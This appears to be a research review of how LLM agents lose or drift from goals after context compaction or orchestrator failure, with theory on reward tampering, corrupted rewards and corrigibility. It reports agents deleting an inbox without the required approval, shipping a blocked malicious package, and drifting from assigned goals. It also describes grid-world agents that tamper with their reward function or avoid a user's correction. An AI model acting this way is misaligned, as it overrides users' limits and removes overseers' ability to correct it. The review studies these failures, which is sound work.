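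A small change to the standing instructions prevented many invented restrictions. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that explained where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still requested the approvals they needed.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The software can also keep the rules in a separate block of text that compaction never changes, and insert them word for word after every summary. Chen calls this constraint pinning. In Chen's main experiment, compaction raised violations from 0% to 30%, and pinning brought them back to 0% for all seven models.

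The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token context. Pinning the rules also did not make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague, when the rules were pinned, and 90% when the rules were in the full context.

Pinning did better here than the reminder did in the inbox experiment, where deletions still occurred in 13% of sessions. But Chen's agents made only one decision after compaction, while the inbox agent could continue for hundreds of steps and had many more chances to break the rule.

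Someone also has to identify which rules to pin. Chen's experiment supplied them in advance, but in a real session they may be scattered among hundreds of messages. Wang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to read each user message and copy lasting constraints into a separate list. The list retained 90% to 95% of the constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to 93%–96% on a test where guessing would give 50%. The model took at most 13 seconds to read the user messages in a 100,000-token history.

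Where a rule is stored also affects whether an agent follows it after compaction. Chen found that compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the user gave the same rule during the conversation, and by 45 when it came from a memory entry in the history. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, after the deletions, Yue's agent wrote the approval rule into a memory file that survives compaction, though such a file helps only if the agent rereads it after compaction.

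A stored rule can also become outdated. An instruction to wait for approval should stop applying once the user approves. Wang and colleagues' procedure adds new rules to the list and skips duplicates, but it has no step for removing a rule the user has lifted, so an agent could keep asking for permission it already has.

Even a current, complete list works only if the model follows it. In the reconstructed inbox, the delete tool worked without checking for the user's approval. If the email software had required that approval, it would have blocked the deletions in the 30 sessions without a reminder and in the 13 with one.

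## What do subordinate agents do when the agent directing them fails?

Compaction removes an instruction that an agent has already received. A subordinate agent (a worker) can also lose its goal when the orchestrator that writes its instructions makes a mistake, relies on old information or stops responding. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that workers generally can't see the full task, so an orchestrator's failures affect all of them.

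### How an orchestrator passes on a goal

*Agents that Matter* (2026) describes one such team in detail:

1. The lead agent writes a plan that gives each worker an objective and a focus.
2. The workers carry out their parts with tools, such as document search, that the lead agent doesn't have.
3. Before each new round of work, the lead agent reads everyone's findings and sends the workers short messages.
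4. After each round, it decides whether the team has enough evidence or should continue.
5. When the team stops or runs out of time, the lead agent writes the final answer.

If the software can't read the plan, it gives each worker a generic instruction instead. The instruction looks normal but contains little of the user's purpose.

The design also suggests that if the lead agent stopped responding after sending out the plan, each worker would still have its objective in its context and could finish its current round. But no worker would learn what the others had found, and no agent would write the answer or decide when to stop. In a second version of the team, the workers also see one another's findings, which would partly make up for the loss of the lead agent.

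An orchestrator can distort a goal while working normally. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent had private files and acted for its own person or organization, and in many scenarios a lead agent had to combine the work of several specialists. When agents delegated subtasks, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as a price ceiling or a required approval. Lead agents routinely filed the final result before hearing back from the agents they had consulted, especially in larger teams. Some agents acted on expired approvals.

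The other agents rarely caught such mistakes. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents also noticed contradictions without acting on them. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's 18-day restocking estimate conflicted with a warehouse list showing units in stock, but still gave up on the purchase. In a software release, the security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, and the release agent shipped it anyway. The researchers relied partly on automatic labeling and made no claims about how often each failure occurs.

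*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies coordination failures in 1,702 recorded runs, and 1,379 of these involved a moderator, supervisor or hierarchy that chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or amplified an error. About 61% of the labels in this group describe teams that kept changing direction, 24% describe a supervisor that failed to ask the right questions or preserve corrections, and 15% describe a wrong choice of final answer, so a single bad decision was seldom the problem.

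An orchestrator may also fail to delegate, which can happen after a bonus for delegating fades during training. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a user of CrewAI, a framework for building agent teams, who complained that the manager model "does not seem to delegate the query to other agents". The study classifies 22.0% of the issues it examined as orchestration and execution problems.

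### Five failures in a chain of calculations

These studies observe failures after the fact. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that caused failures deliberately. The experiment used five failures from MAST, a taxonomy that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. MAST sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories, based on more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks.

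The task was a series of calculations, each using the result of the one before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the stages, and the researchers inserted one failure into its prompt. They then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan approval involving an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. The table shows how often the final result was still correct, based on 30 runs per failure in each version.

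| Injected failure | Plain calculations | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong information | 0% | 0% |
| Reports from other agents conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

The model did the calculation itself when a tool failed, and sometimes guessed the intended operation when the instruction was ambiguous. Chen and colleagues suggest that the business roles made guessing easier, but the difference between 30% and 40% is only three runs. The decline from 100% to 70% for tool errors is less likely to be due to chance.

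Retrying did not help with the last three failures. For example, suppose a stage should pass the number 12 to a worker that doubles it, but the corrupted context gives 15 instead. The worker returns 30, which is correct for its input but wrong for the task. If the orchestrator asks it to try again with the same input, it returns 30 again. Retrying only made the system detect the error later.

The damage also grew with the length of the chain. In chains of seven stages, each of these three failures corrupted five later stages. An ambiguous instruction corrupted 3.7 on average, and a tool error corrupted none. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the design partly guarantees this, because every stage needs the previous result. A team whose workers had separate sources of information might be better at keeping such an error from spreading.

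Results were similar for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both recovered from every tool error, and neither recovered from wrong information or acting too early. Opus recovered from 10% of the conflicting reports. It handled 10% of the ambiguous instructions, compared with 33% for Sonnet, so a more capable model was not clearly better at working out what an orchestrator meant.

The main limitation is that one Claude model played every role. The injected text simulated an orchestrator's mistakes, but there was no separate orchestrator that could fail.

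Chen and colleagues also tested how an orchestrator decides what to do with a task, such as calling a tool or splitting the task into parts. A router that relied on keywords and labels was right in all 16 cases where these matched the task and wrong in all 10 where they were missing or misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the task descriptions and got every case right. A simple text-matching program with no language model also got those 10 cases right, so the keyword router failed because of what it read rather than because the cases were difficult.

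### Repairing the cause of a failure

In another *OrchestraBench* test, the researchers allowed the model to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the failures other than tool errors when they also gave it the correct value from the previous stage, but from only 8% when they didn't. The model could repair a corrupted instruction if it had something reliable to compare it with, but it rarely detected the corruption on its own.

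Babu and Agrawal tested a more selective approach in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (June 2026). Their orchestrator classifies a failure before choosing a repair. It may retry after a timeout, correct a badly formed request, fetch new documents when the old ones are out of date, or cross-check sources that disagree. It then verifies the result. The table shows the share of tasks completed on a benchmark of 100 tasks with injected faults.

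| Method | Main test | Only one recovery attempt allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a repair that fits the failure | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Retry | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| Replan the whole task | 93.8% | 88.2% |

The advantage is largest when the orchestrator has only one attempt, because it can't try again after a wrong repair. In a separate test with plausible but wrong results, verification reduced undetected errors to zero.

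These figures probably overstate what the method would achieve elsewhere. Babu and Agrawal defined both the kinds of failure and the available repairs, and the main benchmark used simulated tools with predictable behavior. The faults affected the tools, their outputs and the context, but the orchestrator kept working, and without it nothing could have chosen a repair.

### Does anyone remove the orchestrator?

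*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) came closer to this case by terminating agents at random during tasks. The paper's own system, also called MA-Mesh, attaches a monitoring program to every agent. If an agent doesn't respond in time, or repeatedly fails a check by its peers, a separate agent creates a replacement with a revised description of the same role. The table shows success rates with GPT-4.1 mini on tasks that involve building programs with graphical interfaces.

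| System | No faults | Agents terminated at random |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 66.0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% |
| RTADev | 66.3% | 21.9% |
| AgentVerse | 66.5% | 32.9% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% |

MetaGPT and RTADev, which use teams with fixed roles, lost more accuracy when agents were terminated than AgentVerse and EvoMAC, which organize their own teams. A fixed team may have no other agent that can take over a missing role. Adding the MA-Mesh monitoring layer to MetaGPT raised its accuracy by an average of 43.7 percentage points, which suggests that much of the loss came from having no way to replace an agent. But these averages cover every agent that the software happened to terminate, so they don't show what losing the orchestrator alone would do.

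In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the agents running but interfered with their messages. In more than 29,000 runs, they compared a hierarchy, a flat team, and a sequence in which each agent passes its work to the next. When messages were missing, late or incomplete, the flat team completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequence 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%.

However, a flat structure gave almost no extra protection against lost instructions. When the fault affected an instruction to act or the result of a tool, the three structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the flat structure's advantage was in handling faults in the final handoff, where workers send their results to the agent that checks them or makes the decision. In the flat team, that agent could often get the same evidence by another route.

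About a fifth of the failed runs for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when only part of a message was missing, because the receiving agent still had something readable to work with. A worker is likely to carry out half an instruction, whereas it may wait or report a timeout if it gets none.

Zhou and colleagues did not apply their faults to the controller's first message because losing it can prevent the team from starting. So none of these experiments removes only the orchestrator partway through a task. The results suggest that the workers would do better if they had another source for the goal and another agent could take over coordination, but nobody has tested this directly.

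### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from an instruction that is still in its context. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal drift and measures it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and stakeholder messages that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to change.

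The researchers scored drift by how far the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks fell compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. With ordinary instructions, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model. Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in a long context.

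Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models in March 2026. They measured drift from the agent's current holdings:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable − unsuitable) / total

A drift score of 0 means that the agent follows its goal completely, and 1 means that it follows the opposite goal. A fund with $80 million in stocks that suit its goal and $20 million in stocks that don't has a score of 0.2. Over 30 rounds of pressure to abandon profit for low emissions, all the newer models stayed close to 0, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

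The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. The newer models still had the instruction to maximize profits, but their context also included the weaker model's messages and decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, though only GPT-5.1 did so in every variation of the experiment.

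Part of this drift came from leaving the old portfolio in place. In a variation where the goal changed partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini also no longer recovered reliably when the instructions didn't state that the budget included existing holdings. But this doesn't explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the portfolio worse after they took over.

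A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds, without announcing it in a new message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. An orchestrator could therefore send a correct new goal to a worker that keeps following the old one because its context is full of examples of doing so.

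The takeover test used a single recorded run of GPT-4o mini, and the models date from 2025. The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the instructions gave priority to insured patients and the pressure was to put the sickest first. Most models returned to the assigned goal there, and only Qwen3-235B still deviated noticeably after taking over from a model under pressure. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have helped. They recommend monitoring the context closely when several agents work on one long task.

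### Agents with no task at all

A worker that loses its orchestrator usually still has its old objective and a record of its work. In the extreme case, an agent has neither. Szeider (2025) tested this case in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* by giving six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and telling them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its closing note from one cycle became the input to the next.

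| Model | Building projects | Experimenting on itself | Philosophizing about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 chose to study ant colonies, designed a search algorithm based on them and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code and found four bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong, then planned to predict only the general type of action. Claude Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, a philosophical puzzle about identity, and applied it to itself. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended.

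Szeider attributes these patterns to training data and model design, not to self-awareness. The experiment is also weaker evidence about default behavior than its title suggests. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose something to explore, so it could hardly do nothing. The agents had only a memory and a message tool, so they could do little except write. Most models ran with settings that make their output less random, which may have made the three runs more alike. The operator's answers also influenced some of the runs.

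*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) reports less varied results from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which could read and write files and run code. When it had no request from a user, it had to set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that tested for perfect or square numbers, all of which are common exercises in training data. It explored its files only when its instructions encouraged it to, and then it often kept reading the same ones.

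The agent's notes also determined what it did next. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often set itself the same task again. When a user asked for something more original, the agent changed its next task accordingly, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

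## What should an agent do when the source of its goal is gone?

An agent that loses its instructions or its orchestrator may carry on, drift or make up a task, depending on its training and context. Most work on what it should do concerns idealized planners, which predict the results of their possible actions and choose the ones that best serve their goals. Language-model agents fit this description only loosely, so the results below show which behavior best serves a capable planner's goal, and a particular model may act differently.

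### Two readings of a delegated goal

Suppose an orchestrator tells the coding assistant to add a password-reset page and then crashes. If the assistant's goal is to do what the orchestrator said, the crash doesn't change the goal, because the original message fully specifies it. But the goal also stays the same if the user cancels the page, so the assistant would still aim to add it.

If the goal is instead to follow the orchestrator's instructions, now and in the future, the assistant can accept a cancellation. After the crash, however, this goal has no content because the orchestrator no longer gives instructions. A planner may also have a reason to interfere with the orchestrator. If it earns one point for each instruction it completes and usually receives ten a day, it loses ten points a day after a crash, so it gains by protecting or restarting the orchestrator. It would gain even more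 by getting the orchestrator to send a hundred trivial instructions.

### Rocks, diamonds and a changeable reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this difference with a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area and earns, at each step,

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

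Each θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts with the wrong values, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on a special tile.

With one diamond and two rocks, the agent can earn at most 2 per step under the initial function and 1 under the corrected one. If it flips only the diamond number, everything counts as +1 and it can earn 3. Its behavior depends on which reward function it uses to evaluate its plans.

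| How the agent plans | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever function will be in force later | Sets both numbers to +1 | Diamonds and rocks |
| By its current function, knowing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the special tiles | Rocks |
| By its current function, as if it would always follow that function | Neither avoids the user nor uses the special tiles | Diamonds |

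An ordinary reinforcement learning agent judges its plans by whatever reward function will be in place later, so it gains from tampering with that function. Judging plans by the current function removes that gain, because points under a changed function don't count. But an agent whose current function rewards collecting rocks will avoid the user if it foresees a correction that would make it stop collecting them.

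The agent that ignores this effect has no reason to make a detour. It sets off to collect rocks, passes the user on the way, receives the correction and collects diamonds from then on. But it has no reason to seek a correction either, so if the user were off its route, it would go on collecting rocks. For the same reason, it wouldn't repair a broken connection to its source.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two current-function designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent that guards its function resists both good and corrupted updates, while one that ignores future changes accepts both. These conclusions also hold only if the reward function has no direct effect on the world. For example, if other agents could read the function, an agent might change its own to convince them that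 it will cooperate.

They also describe a third approach, direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximize the reward the user intends and treats the user's updates as evidence of what that reward is. In the grid world, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible. If the user later disappeared, the agent would still have its best estimate of the intended reward. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how the updates relate to it. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. Wanting more information can also be dangerous, since the agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

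### Can an agent tell that its reward is corrupt?

A direct learner needs some way to recognize bad evidence. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that it can't do this without further assumptions (*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, 2017). Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, gives every state a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which the agent doesn't know, turns the true reward into the observed one.

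One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0.2 for baking cakes. Two worlds, among others, fit these observations:

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

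In world A, the sensor works. In world B, every true reward is 1 minus its value in world A, but the corrupted sensor gives the same readings as in world A, so the robot can't distinguish the worlds and behaves the same way in both. Compared with the best choice in each world, always showering loses 0.8 per step in world B, and always baking loses 0.8 per step in world A. Choosing by coin flip limits the average loss to 0.4 per step in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

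The general theorem has the same form. If any combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, if all of a judge's verdicts were reversed, an agent could not detect the reversal from the scores alone.

Assuming that only a few states are corrupt doesn't solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with as few as two corrupt states in which a Bayesian agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, still loses almost as much as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, the loss can reach 0.9 per step. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence from other states that a corrupt state's high reward is false.

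### Independent sources

The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from elsewhere. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower, and the short circuit would not affect the answer. Suppose that at most q states corrupt what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either

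- from at least one state that is known to be safe, or
- from more than 2q different states.

With q = 1, three vantage points are enough, because at most one can be wrong, which leaves a correct majority. According to the paper, careful human evaluations made while the agent is back in the laboratory should meet the first condition. Stories about human behavior could meet the second, since an agent can hear about a situation from almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor helps less, because the supervisor's actions mostly concern situations near the agent's current one.

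The proof depends on the number of corrupt vantage points, so adding sources that share an error doesn't help. The majority vote of five judges described earlier had this problem because the judges made the same mistakes about former capitals. A backup orchestrator would have it too if it read the same faulty summary as the first.

### Choosing at random among good options

When no other source is available, an agent can reduce the risk by optimizing less. One way is quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor, in which the agent chooses at random among all the options that score above a threshold. If a corrupt state has the highest score, an agent that always maximizes will choose it, but a random choice among many high-scoring options will probably miss it.

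Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues set the threshold at 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968, and assume that good states are common enough for at least 32 states to score above it. The agent picks one of these at random and stays there. It has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise its true reward is at least 0.968. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, which is about 0.06 below the maximum. Under the same conditions, agents that don't randomize can lose nearly all the reward.

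The guarantee weakens as the share of corrupt states grows. If 10% are corrupt, the same formula allows a loss of 0.53. The guarantee also depends on having many good options, and the researchers varied that number in a small simulation. It had one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

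| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard algorithm that seeks the highest reward | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random choice above 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random choice above 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random choice above 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Randomizing helped in every column, but individual runs varied widely because an agent could settle on the corrupt tile by chance. With one good tile and a threshold of 0.8, the simulated agent scored 0.05, well below the 0.45 an idealized agent would have averaged by choosing evenly between the good tile and the corrupt one.

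### Goals that refer to things the agent no longer believes in

A goal can also fail when its source is honest and the message arrives intact. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. For example, the agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer work out how well a situation meets its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the set of things a model contains.

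An agent that only maximizes an incoming reward signal avoids the crisis, since it receives the same signal whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this solution because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate the signal. An agent that always follows the source of its goal has the same weakness.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal into the new model. A map φ converts each state in the new model into probabilities over states in the old one. The value of a new state is the average, under those probabilities, of the values that U assigns to the old states. The agent chooses φ and a second map in the other direction so that each model predicts the other's movements between states and observations as accurately as possible.

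The test case is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four cells and wants to stand at the right end, then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. A computer search found this translation:

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as it should. If the original goal had been to stand in the second cell, the translation would have given new cell 2 a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the method can also show where a translated goal becomes ambiguous.

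The search did not always find the same solution, and this was the best of ten attempts. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also uses only the structure of the two models. If the user wanted the agent at the right end because of a door there, and the door turned out to be next to cell 4, the translated goal would not reflect what the user wanted.

### Reading a reward as evidence of what its designer meant

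The purpose behind a goal is what inverse reward design tries to recover. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. It treats the reward function a designer wrote as an observation about the one the designer intended, and assumes that the designer chose it because it produced good behavior in the situations they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(intended | written) ∝ P(intended) × P(written | intended, expected situations)

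where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the agent's prior belief about what the designer wants. The second is the probability that a designer with that intention would have written this reward.

Suppose a developer rewards the coding assistant for passing tests and finishing quickly, with only small practice projects in mind. The assistant then works on a live system where deleting customer records would speed up a task. The reward as written has no penalty for deleting them, so the assistant would score higher if it did.

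But practice projects contain no customer records, so the developer would have written the same reward whether deletion was harmless or disastrous. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that deletion is acceptable, and the assistant keeps its prior belief. If it believes that deletion has a 10% chance of losing 100 points and a 90% chance of gaining 5, the expected result is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so it leaves the records alone.

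The method needs no further contact with the source, so it can be used after the source is gone. But it depends heavily on the prior. If the assistant had put the risk at 1%, deletion would have had an expected value of +3.95. The agent also needs an accurate idea of which situations the designer considered. If a developer had deliberately set no penalty for deleting temporary files, the assistant would be too cautious with them. As with direct learning, the agent can't discover such mistakes from the reward itself.

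### Corrigibility toward an absent principal

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the agent focus on staying correctable rather than on working out the right goal. A corrigible agent lets its principal, the person or group it serves, correct it or shut it down. Ordinary goals give an agent a reason to resist this. In an example from *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an AI gets no reward if it stops, because its goal remains unfulfilled, so ignoring a stop request is never worse for it than obeying, and sometimes better. If it can't ignore the request, its best choice is to "unplug".

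*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training models whose only goal is to empower the principal to guide and correct them. Such a model would explain its reasoning, ask for advice before ambiguous or irreversible decisions, and accept changes to its goals. Wilbin, introducing an interview with Harms, explains that corrigibility should be the only goal because a second aim, such as curing cancer, would give the agent reasons to resist any correction that interfered with it.

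The proposal is still a research plan, with no experiments reported. Potham and Harms hypothesize that a nearly corrigible model would help its principal fix the remaining flaws. They suggest, for example, testing whether a model follows a new instruction that conflicts with an old one. The simulated investment funds in the previous section came close to such a test, and some models kept pursuing the old goal.

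The theory doesn't explain why the new instruction should take priority. Suppose the principal tells the agent on Monday to run every test before each commit, and on Tuesday to run only the quick ones. The reason can't be that the agent serves only the principal as they are now, because every instruction takes time to arrive and such an agent would never act on any of them. The agent could assume that the principal still endorses any instruction they haven't withdrawn. But then its obedience would depend on a guess about what the principal wants, and an agent confident in its guess might see no need to listen to them.

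Perhaps the agent should follow Tuesday's instruction over Monday's because the principal knows more by Tuesday. But people also forget things, and by the same argument the agent could refuse today's instruction because the principal will know even more tomorrow. In law, a later statute similarly overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it, usually on the grounds that the later legislature knew about the earlier law and could choose to replace it. This reasoning fits Tuesday's principal well, but Monday's principal also knew they might change their mind and gave the instruction anyway.

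A better answer is that recent instructions matter because the principal must be able to correct the agent, and corrections come after the instructions they correct. If the earliest instruction always won, no correction could take effect. Counting every instruction equally would be nearly as bad, since after 30 daily instructions to run every test, the principal would need 31 contrary ones to change the agent's behavior. A short delay before the agent obeys would do little harm, but a delay of years would remove the principal's control.

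This also suggests that when a principal is silent, an old instruction stays in force as long as the principal could still withdraw it. If the principal has died or disappeared, nobody can correct the agent's mistakes, so it should finish what it was told to do, leave a note explaining the situation and become inactive. If the principal named a successor, the agent should serve that person instead.

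The agent first has to recognize that the principal is gone. Suppose a user normally replies on 90% of days, and the agent starts with a 1% belief that the user has left for good. Each silent day multiplies the odds that the user has left by ten, so the probability reaches about 50% after two silent days and 91% after three. For a user who replies on only half of all days, it takes seven silent days to pass 50%. An agent with a fixed time limit would therefore give up on some users too early and wait too long for others.

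### Continue, stop, infer or ask someone else

These theories support four responses to a missing source, each with its own assumptions.

| Response | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the last instruction | The instruction was right, still fits, and refers to things in the agent's current model | The user has cancelled the task, or the message was wrong from the start |
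| Stop | The agent can recognize that the source is gone, and inactivity is safe | An ordinary silence looks like an absence, or half-finished work does damage |
| Infer what the source intended | The agent's prior includes the right answer, and it understands how the source chose the instruction | The agent is confident in a wrong reading that nobody can correct |
| Seek a new source | Another source has the authority to decide and does not share the old one's errors | The agent picks a source that is easy to please, or a copy of the faulty one |

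The best response can change from one step of a task to the next. For the assistant whose orchestrator crashed after requesting the password-reset page, suppose that building the page in a separate copy of the code gains 10 points if the user still wants it and loses 2 if not. Building it is then better than stopping as long as the probability that the user no longer wants it is below 83%. If releasing an unwanted page to customers would lose 100 points instead of 2, releasing it is better than stopping only when that probability is below 9%.

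Asking the user can be better than either option. If p is 5%, releasing the page without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points on average. If the delay from asking loses one point and the user answers truthfully, the average rises to 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. It is also better to ask the user than a second orchestrator, because the first orchestrator was only passing on the user's request.
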